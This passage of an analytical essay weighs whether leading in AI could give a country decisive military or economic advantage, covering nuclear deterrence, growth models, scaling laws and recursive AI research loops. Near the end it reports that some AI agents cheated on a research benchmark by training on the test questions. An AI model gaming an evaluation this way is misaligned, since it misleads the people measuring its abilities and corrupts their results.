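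Mateusz also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal where perhaps a few hundred people at most live with Stone Age technology. They have violently resisted attempts at contact, and no industrial country has imposed its will on them. But as Mateusz acknowledges, nobody has much to gain from doing so, so this case is little evidence of what a powerful, determined state could do.

These examples show that a stronger side's ability to impose its will depends heavily on how much harm it will accept. The United States could have destroyed North Vietnam with nuclear weapons and chose not to. Mateusz thinks advocates of racing want an advantage that would let the United States impose its values by morally acceptable means and make them last. That is a higher standard than Bostrom's, which sets no limit on cruelty. A ruthless government might therefore have a decisive advantage where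 a more scrupulous one with the same technology would not.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas, however, may be evidence that a lead doesn't have to be overwhelming to be decisive. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. In his 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argues that the Spaniards' technology was better than their opponents' but not enormously so, and that experience and cunning accounted for much of the rest of their advantage.

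The usual objection is that the conquistadors had help. Tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, above all from Tlaxcala, fought alongside Cortés, smallpox killed many of the defenders, and Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, partly answers the point about disease, because he seized important ports around the Indian Ocean, where people had no special vulnerability to European illnesses. But holding ports is much less than ruling the lands behind them. Even in Peru, the last Inca state survived until 1572.

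The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. China and the United States are in a very different position, because they have studied each other for decades, both have advanced AI, and each could destroy the other's cities. The conquests are evidence that a small force can sometimes win by exploiting divisions and surprise, but they are poor evidence about a prepared rival with nuclear weapons.

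### Outgrowing the rest of the world

The most peaceful route to decisive advantage is economic. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the leading country in AI could come to produce almost all of the world's output without attacking anyone. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thinks that once robots can do physical work, economic growth could reach tens of per cent a year.

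Suppose a country produces 25 per cent of the world's output and grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. At first its economy is a third the size of all the others together. To produce 90 per cent of world output, it must become nine times their size, so the ratio has to rise 27-fold. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.3/1.03, or about 1.262, each year. The time needed is

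ln 27 / ln 1.262 ≈ 14 years

The country would pass 50 per cent in just under five years. The result depends heavily on how fast the others grow. If they grew by 20 per cent a year instead of 3, the country would need about 41 years to reach 90 per cent.

Forethought proposes a mechanism by which growth itself could keep accelerating. Once AI and robots do the work, a country can invest its output in more workers, which produce more output, which pays for still more workers. In the simplest model each country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so output follows

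Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and c is a constant. Take two countries that do not trade or share technology, with outputs of 60 and 40, and choose c so that they begin by growing at 3 and 2 per cent a year. After 20 years the larger country produces 69 per cent of the total, after 30 years 86 per cent and after 33 years 98 per cent. Under ordinary exponential growth at equal rates it would have stayed at 60 per cent for ever. The formula eventually gives infinite output, so it can only describe a limited period, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

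Countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc, so a country with 25 per cent of world output could not outgrow a bloc with the other 75 per cent. It would first need more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly meet this condition. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

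The best objection is that technology spreads. Suppose American companies have the best AI. The workers, factories and raw materials that would make it most valuable are mostly in other countries, so the companies would compete to sell their services there. American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, and Germany would then have the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that make its own economy richer. Forethought concludes that one country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. Forethought thinks the most likely way is an alliance that extends today's controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also attempt it.

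A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disagreed, arguing that leaks and spying happen at a human pace. If the leader progresses a hundred times faster than normal, it makes a century's worth of normal progress in the year it takes to steal a secret. This argument is stronger for espionage than for trade, because a company that sells its newest robots abroad gives up the secret immediately.

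Resources in space could make an economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the energy of the solar system would have vastly more energy than everyone else. Forethought is not sure that a country with 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of these resources. But if a country already had 90 per cent of world output, taking 90 per cent of the resources would prevent others from catching up once technology stopped improving.

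Forethought considers it unlikely that a company could do the same, though more plausible than it sounds. It imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots, and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in those nine months. If it doubled once a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period soon after AGI, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. Forethought later decided that fast enough doubling was more plausible if AI software had first improved explosively. The company would also need its own government not to intervene while it built an industrial base that could switch to making weapons.

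Rivals would have a long time, 14 or 33 years, to see that they were becoming irrelevant, and Forethought deliberately does not consider whether they would intervene by force. Producing 90 per cent of the world's goods also does not give a country control over other countries. A country that had fallen behind might be richer than ever in absolute terms, and if it had nuclear weapons it could still refuse to obey.

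### New weapons and mass-produced robots

A faster route would be to turn AI directly into military power. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He predicts robot armies, swarms of autonomous drones and weapons of mass destruction a thousand times more destructive than today's. On this view, a lead of a few years in AI would give a country military technology generations ahead of its opponent's.

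The case that AI could provide a decisive advantage rests partly on speed of invention and partly on quantity. If robots build the factories that build robots, a robot army that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years. The leader could then sustain losses that no human army could.

The main doubt about the first part is that knowing how to fight does not remove the physical difficulty of fighting. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* describes how defenders disperse under cover, combine different kinds of forces and give up territory to gain time. An AI that could simulate this perfectly might find the way through the defences with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy.

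Another difficulty Fearon raises is the delay between having an idea and fielding a weapon. A brilliant design for a drone swarm still needs factories, suppliers, training and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree with one another. He guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers once several states had it, because attackers have to cross open ground, which better surveillance and targeting make more dangerous. Drones have already helped both attackers and defenders, including Azerbaijan when it conquered Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine in holding back Russian forces.

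These objections weaken the case for clever tactics more than the case for superior numbers. An attacker with a thousand times as many machines might break through despite heavy losses. The delays Fearon describes would also be shorter if AI ran the factories and designed the training. A decisive advantage through robots is therefore plausible against a country without nuclear weapons, provided that the leader has years to build them and nobody else is building as fast.

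### Cyber attack

A cyber attack needs no factories, and one working program can be used in thousands of places at once. Aschenbrenner imagines "superhuman hacking" that could cripple much of an adversary's military force. Fearon agrees that AGI would probably speed up the penetration of military systems, which already happens with existing software. Such attacks can also disable equipment, and he gives the example of Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

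A whole country's armed forces are a difficult target, though, because they use many separate systems and keep some disconnected from outside networks. The defender could also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker exploited them.

Fearon also expects a loss of command and communications to be temporary, so an attacker would have to follow it with missiles or an invasion, or bring down the government. He thinks cyber weapons might even discourage war, because if both sides suspect that someone has penetrated their systems, neither can be confident that a complex operation will work. But he concedes that a state able to remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its opponent's networks could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while.

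### Neutralising nuclear deterrents

Nuclear deterrence between great powers depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Rodriguez, who interviewed Carnegie Endowment scholars Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, reports that they think whether AI can undermine this ability matters more for global security than how much AI boosts economies or conventional forces. As long as the second-strike capability survives, even a state with a massive lead in AI cannot fully impose its will on a nuclear rival.

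Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the bigger and more skilful side usually wins however much the other cares. Between nuclear states, he argues, war is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can raise its bid even after losing on the battlefield, so the result depends on how much each side cares about the issue. A state with superior AI could lose such a contest to a more determined one.

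To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would have to destroy the rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or build an almost perfect defence against them. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence might make either possible. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines and missile launchers that move by road. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces. For defence, robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

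Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat both approaches. A first strike has to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same moment. Suppose there are 200 such targets and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each. It would destroy all of them only 13 per cent of the time. Even at 99.9 per cent per target, at least one would survive in 18 per cent of attacks, and one may be enough to destroy a city.

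The chances may not be independent. A sensor that can find one submarine may be able to find them all, but a single mistake in its design could also cause it to miss them all. An attacker also has no way to test the complete plan against the real enemy, which Fearon emphasises more than any particular technical obstacle. However intelligent the AI, it would have to estimate the odds of a unique event that depends on thousands of uncertain steps.

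The defender can make those odds worse fairly cheaply. It can add decoys, hide weapons at sea or in remote orbits, and move forces at random, in ways no computer could anticipate. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent to sensors, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. To protect against cyber attack, a state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from other networks more thoroughly and encrypt its orders using paper tables of random codes. Many of these measures need no advanced AI.

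Missile defence is a similar contest between measure and countermeasure. The usual objection is that defence costs too much. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, which means the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. This ratio could reverse if AI automated most of the design and production of military equipment in the leading country alone. If interceptors cost $500,000 each, for instance, the defender would spend half as much as the attacker. But Aschenbrenner's version uses thousands of interceptors per missile. Even at that price, stopping one missile would cost at least $500 million, so his version needs a much larger industrial lead.

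A state facing cheaper interceptors could also deliver a bomb in other ways. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes. Aschenbrenner's side can reply that superintelligence would detect the smugglers. Fearon compares this style of debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He also argues that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

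Time is a more serious problem for Fearon's case. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons only give a state time to build a more resilient deterrent, and that a state without comparable AI will not build it fast enough. Fearon accepts that speed could matter, but a government can use existing technology to prepare many of his countermeasures years before its rival has superintelligence. His argument is persuasive for the United States, Russia and China, which have the means to protect large forces. It is weaker for a state with a few dozen poorly protected weapons, and it does not apply to the great majority of states, which have no nuclear weapons. A leader in AI might therefore be able to dictate to most of the world's governments without having a decisive advantage over all of them.

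### Gains short of domination

Even a nuclear power can lose a lot without being conquered. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence still allows coercion, intense competition and even war. Fearon thinks an early lead in military AI could help a state take or hold territory that matters less to its opponent than survival. He gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where better targeting might matter.

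Mateusz describes two outcomes in which the United States wins the AI race without gaining total dominance. It might be able to defeat China and its partners in a war, but only with heavy losses. Or it might gain a much better bargaining position but still have to compromise. Most advocates of racing recommend getting ahead but do not explain how the United States would use such a lead. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies is an exception.

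In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a framework for such cases, Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, which covers how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) introduces it by noting that analysts have studied AGI's effect on competition between the two countries less rigorously than the possibility of AGI itself. It is useful to treat influence as something either country can gain or lose by degrees, rather than as a prize for building AGI first, because the second country to build it could use it better than the first.

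These smaller prizes are still worth competing for, but past arms races offered similar ones. If AI offered nothing more, the case that AI races are more intense than any before them would have to rest on AI's returns to investment or on mistaken beliefs.

### Why belief matters more than fact

Competitors respond to the prize they expect, so they can race hard for an advantage that nobody can obtain. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller attribute the danger of an all-out race to such expectations. They want the United States to prepare for AGI, whoever reaches it first, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing defences against AI-enabled forces.

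Even a weak belief in a decisive advantage can greatly increase spending. Suppose two governments think that winning the AI race has a 95 per cent chance of bringing an ordinary prize worth 10 and a 5 per cent chance of bringing a decisive advantage worth 1,000. The expected prize is then 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000, or 59.5. In a Tullock contest with k = 1, each government spends a quarter of the expected prize, which is about 15. Without the small chance of a decisive advantage, each would have spent 2.5. If that advantage turns out to be impossible, the two governments will together have spent about three times what the prize was worth, even though both thought an ordinary prize was 95 per cent likely.

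Fearon's case may do little to calm the race even if he is right. By this calculation, he would have to convince governments that the chance of a decisive advantage is well below 5 per cent, not merely that it is unlikely, to reduce their effort much. Governments that are especially afraid of losing would need still more reassurance, because they may give a small chance of subjugation more weight than this simple average does.

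Mistaken beliefs about the balance of power could also cause a war that would not otherwise happen. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not it can do it. In another chapter, Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues likewise expect unjustified fears of a first strike to make states quicker to shoot in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might also be tempted to automate its decision to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this.

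Such fears may lead a government to attack the rival's AI project instead. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate through AI. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides this idea into a prediction that the threat of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone, and a recommendation that the United States and China advance slowly together under that threat. If the prediction is right, the belief that AI offers a decisive advantage helps prevent any country from gaining one, because the closer a country seems to be, the more reason others have to stop it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, however, argues that deterrence will fail in a winner-takes-all contest, because a state may consider the loss of its sovereignty worse than the risk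 of mutual destruction.

Experience may be slow to correct an exaggerated belief in AI's decisive advantage. If a country leads in AI for a year and gains only some customers and a better bargaining position, its leaders can conclude that AI offers no decisive advantage, but they can just as easily conclude that this model was not powerful enough and the next one will be.

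## Returns to investment: whether each further investment buys more

The second premise of the argument for unusual intensity is that doubling the investment in AI more than doubles what it buys. People who say this can mean three things. Some mean scaling, in which a model improves when its developer trains it with more computing power, but this gives diminishing returns on most measures. Others mean a money loop, in which better models earn revenue that pays for still better ones. This loop works but still depends on outside investors. Others mean a research loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. This loop has started, but it is probably too weak at present to keep accelerating by itself.

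### Scaling

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its error measures how badly it predicts. Scaling laws relate this error to the computing power, or compute, and the data that went into training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, still treat a 2022 law known as Chinchilla, by Jordan Hoffmann and others, as the basic model. When model size and data grow together, it comes to roughly

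error = floor + b · compute^(−0.15)

The floor is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The size of the error above the floor is set by b. Suppose this error starts at 100.

| Compute | Error above the floor | Fall since the previous row | Fall per extra unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | |
| 10 | 71 | 29 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 21 | 0.23 |
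| 1,000 | 35 | 15 | 0.016 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes 29 per cent of the remaining error above the floor, so halving that error takes about a hundred times the compute. Each tenfold increase also costs ten times as much as the one before.

A small fall in error can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 2 per cent of steps wrong finishes the job 13 per cent of the time. At 1 per cent it finishes 37 per cent of the time, and at half a per cent, 61 per cent. Mistakes per step differ from errors in predicting text, but if they fall together, a modest technical gain could turn a model nobody would pay for into one that does useful work. The effect eventually shrinks. Going from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent only raises the success rate from 90 to 95 per cent, so further gains have to come from longer or harder jobs.

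Whether returns diminish also depends on the unit of measurement. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of compute adds about 4.5 points. If the first doubling costs an extra $10 million, the tenth costs an extra $5 billion for the same 4.5 points, which looks like sharply diminishing returns. But in their algebra they define capability as the exponential of the index, so each doubling of compute multiplies capability by about 90.

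The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point about chess in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, while their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially, and neither scale is the true measure of progress.

This ambiguity does not matter for a contest. The contest exponent k is the product of a, the technology's returns to spending, and m, the effect of a capability lead on who wins. Switching to a scale on which a is ten times as large makes m a tenth as large, so k stays the same. The scaling laws therefore aren't enough to predict how hard rivals will compete, which also depends on how much an extra 4.5 points changes a company's sales or an army's chances of winning.

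### The money loop

A better model attracts customers, whose payments buy chips and data for a still better model. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-evident that this loop already operates inside AI companies, whatever AI does for the wider economy. If a company reinvests its revenue, the loop accelerates by itself only when 1 per cent more compute and data bring in more than 1 per cent more revenue.

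Growth rates suggest that doubling the compute used to train AI models less than doubles revenue. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, with Anthropic's growing faster, while the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even if all the revenue growth came from added compute, doubling compute would have raised revenue by only about 66 per cent. Software also improved about threefold a year, and counting that improvement as extra compute lowers the figure to about 34 per cent. These estimates are rough because the growth rates cover different periods and customers take time to adopt a new technology.

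AI companies have nevertheless kept expanding, because outside investors finance most of their spending. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current revenue. An AI company can therefore spend far more than it earns while investors are confident, and may have to stop for reasons unrelated to the technology. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

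A large AI company has one kind of increasing return familiar from other industries, because it can spread a fixed cost over more users. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $10 a year to run for each user. The first-year cost per user is $110 with 10 million users, $20 with 100 million and $11 with a billion. The fixed cost includes far more than the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that final runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the other 90 per cent.

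Price competition can wipe out this advantage. Once two companies have each spent their billion on equally good models, at any price above $10 either can gain by undercutting the other. If they keep doing so, customers pay less and neither company recovers its billion. A company avoids this only while its model is clearly better or its customers find it hard to switch.

The next model may also cost more than the last one earned. Suppose a company has revenue of $3 billion a year, spends $1 billion on its next model, and triples its revenue every year. If the cost of a new model quadruples every year, it exceeds revenue after four years, at $256 billion against $243 billion. If the cost only doubles every year, it is $16 billion by then and the company is very profitable. Because chips get cheaper, training costs rise more slowly than the amount of compute.

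Money cannot always buy compute on time either. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over three years the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion. The size of the economy may also eventually limit growth in compute.

The loop matters less to governments, which can pay for AI out of taxes or debt whether or not anybody buys it. A government that relies on private developers, as the American one mostly does, still depends on the loop indirectly.

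### AI that speeds up AI research

The claim about AI research is the most radical of the three, because it would let AI improve quickly even with a fixed supply of chips. Economists model it with a formula they first used for technological progress in general. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that S doubles when a given result takes half the compute. Let E be research effort. Then

growth rate of S = c · E^λ · S^(−β)

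where c is a constant. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as software improves.

When effort and software both grow steadily, λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of software. Software then doubles ρ = λ/β times for each doubling of effort, where ρ is the research-returns ratio.

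Now suppose AI does all the research. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to S. Substituting S for E gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β (ρ above 1), and slows down if λ is smaller (ρ below 1). Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table gives two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

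| λ | β | ρ | Each doubling takes | Three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times as long as the last | 17 months | 45 months |
| 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.11 times as long as the last | 20 months | 100 months |

Software becomes about a thousand times as efficient in under four years in the first case and in more than eight years in the second. But the two cases reach an eightfold improvement only three months apart, so an observer would have trouble telling the start of an intelligence explosion from a burst of progress that was about to fade.

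### Estimates of the research-returns ratio

Researchers usually estimate ρ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold a year for both, which gives a ρ of exactly 1. But the software estimates they collect vary. At the largest scale, one is 2.5-fold a year. Others are threefold, 3.5-fold and tenfold, partly because some count only the initial training and others count everything. If effort triples every year, these figures give values of ρ of 0.83, 1, 1.14 and 2.1. The uncertainty about software growth alone is therefore enough to change the result from a loop that fades to one that accelerates strongly.

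In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated ρ using two measures of effort. The first was the number of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the ranges were wide and included values below 1. The second measure combined OpenAI's compute and staff from 2022 to 2025. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold. With compute given a weight of two thirds, effort grew about 3.2-fold a year while software efficiency grew threefold, which puts ρ at about 0.96.

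Both measures miss a lot of the effort behind better software. The count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research that language models draw on, and OpenAI's payroll leaves out the university research that OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill think university effort has probably grown more slowly than company effort, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise ρ. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

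Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has done much of the work on this question. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth argued that automating AI research could set off a software explosion. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range for ρ from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. We can't learn much from a range this wide, except that nobody has ruled a software explosion in or out. A commenter on LessWrong objected that half the inputs to another of their estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That concern seems fair.

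The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the growth could last. Rendall and colleagues list his *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) among what may be the strongest sceptical arguments. Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow step can hold up a whole process, that resources and physics set limits, and that huge increases in computing power have brought only linear improvement at tasks such as chess. Ord's point about Elo ratings counts against the last objection. The formula already includes the first as β, so the dispute is about how large β is. Slow steps are a bigger problem, because the formula leaves them out.

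Suppose running an AI model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they cut its compute use a hundredfold, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so the model becomes slightly less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until AI has used up the gains in the part it is good at improving. Some parts are also close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

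### How much research AI does now

The formula for the research loop assumed that AI does all the research and that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, neither of which is true yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much a more capable model adds to research effort in practice. Taking ρ as 1, they find that the loop sustains itself if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds at least 15 per cent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

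Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the gains were growing, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold.

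AI's share of the work is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation now log 3.1 working days of effort for every eight hours of human labour. In June the agents were still doing less than the humans. But a day of an agent's work may be worth less than a day of a researcher's, and people may spend more and more of their time on work the agents cannot do.

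*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. If every task is necessary, efficiency alone soon stops helping. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that even infinite copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world.

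Tests of whether AI can do research unaided have given mixed results. In early 2026, Jack Clark's *ImportAI 449* described a benchmark in which agents had to turn a basic language model into a useful one. The best agent scored 23.2 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for the basic models and 51.1 per cent for the versions produced by human teams at the companies that made them. A leading model from September 2025 had scored only 9.9 per cent, so the agents were catching up quickly. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions.

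It is also unclear whether AI is weaker at having ideas or at carrying them out. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and others in which AI's ideas for AI research earned high ratings relative to human ones. But they also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who found in 2026 that AI had weaknesses in both execution and taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. AI developers report that their recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but solve few complex debugging problems. Counting an agent's working hours does not measure any of these differences.

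Better measurement of AI's contributions to research would help, but *Expenditure horizon* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, explains why this is difficult. Reports of those contributions favour the successes. Faster progress in the models would be better evidence, but it appears only after the research has succeeded, and someone then has to work out how much of it came from AI rather than from people and chips.

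### Whether scarce compute blocks the loop

AI researchers need chips to run their experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips. How serious this is depends on how well researchers can substitute thinking for experiments, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or running them at a smaller scale.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually sets the pace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies once AI can replace human researchers:

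- If σ is above 1, growth explodes when ρ is above 1, as in the simple formula.
- If σ is exactly 1, ρ has to be higher. When compute accounts for two thirds of research spending, ρ must be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

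Ho and Whitfill found central estimates of ρ above 1, but because of the middle case they divided the estimates by three, which brought them below 1 in every field.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to researchers, the companies used much more compute per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, well into the range where the loop could run. But models were also growing, so experiments close to the size of the best model became more expensive even as each calculation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these large experiments instead of raw compute, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

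Both estimates rely on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and on the assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute. A different constant fraction would not matter, because the estimates use only changes over time. But if the fraction changed as the companies grew, both estimates could be wrong. I would not put much weight on either number, but the contrast between them is useful because it narrows the dispute to whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

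Even if compute does limit research, the limit may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83, at which an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers with fixed compute would speed up software progress about 30-fold. If compute and researchers start out equally important, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), so it ranges from twofold at a σ of 0.5 to about a thousandfold at 0.91.

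A reader of Davidson's article pointed out that the ratio of researchers to compute has varied enormously over the years without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this a persuasive objection to the simple bottleneck model, but less persuasive when the scarce input is experiments near the size of the best models.

Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that improvements in training methods have helped large models much more than small ones. Better software might then achieve little until a developer had enough chips to use it. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building large models. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for other methods.

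### How fast an explosion could go

If ρ is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, the formula implies an infinite number of doublings within seven and a half years. Nobody expects that to happen, but people often use the formula as a guide to what comes before. Ord argues that it misleads even as a guide, because it treats improvement as continuous. In reality, researchers need time to design, train and test each model before it can help build the next one.

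Ord calls this the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity in a finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time. Larger improvements in each generation are not enough. If every generation takes six months, there are only 20 in ten years, and 20 finite improvements cannot add up to infinity.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets the condition. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on them do the work. After the first doubling the researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The endless series of doublings would be over in four years. But a new chip factory takes years to build and a training run can take months, so Ord thinks the time between generations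 will almost certainly hit a minimum.

He expects growth to speed up while AI replaces slow human steps, then settle at a much faster but steady exponential rate, and finally level off. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, likewise cautions that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily make the next one quicker to develop, and that the cost of checking new systems may rise.

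The research loop could still be fast. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, a year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the outcome depends on returns at levels of capability nobody has reached. Governments may therefore wait too long if they want proof that an explosion has begun, but treating every acceleration as the start of one will sometimes be wrong.

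### Which returns make rivals compete harder

Larger models perform better, and large companies spread their costs over more users. AI also speeds up AI research to some extent. It is still conjecture that this acceleration could become self-sustaining, or that it could do so without more chips.

The money loop mostly raises the prize, V, rather than the contest exponent. Revenue from the customers a company wins this year pays for next year's model, so those customers are worth more than the profit they bring in. Companies therefore have a reason to compete for them even at a loss.

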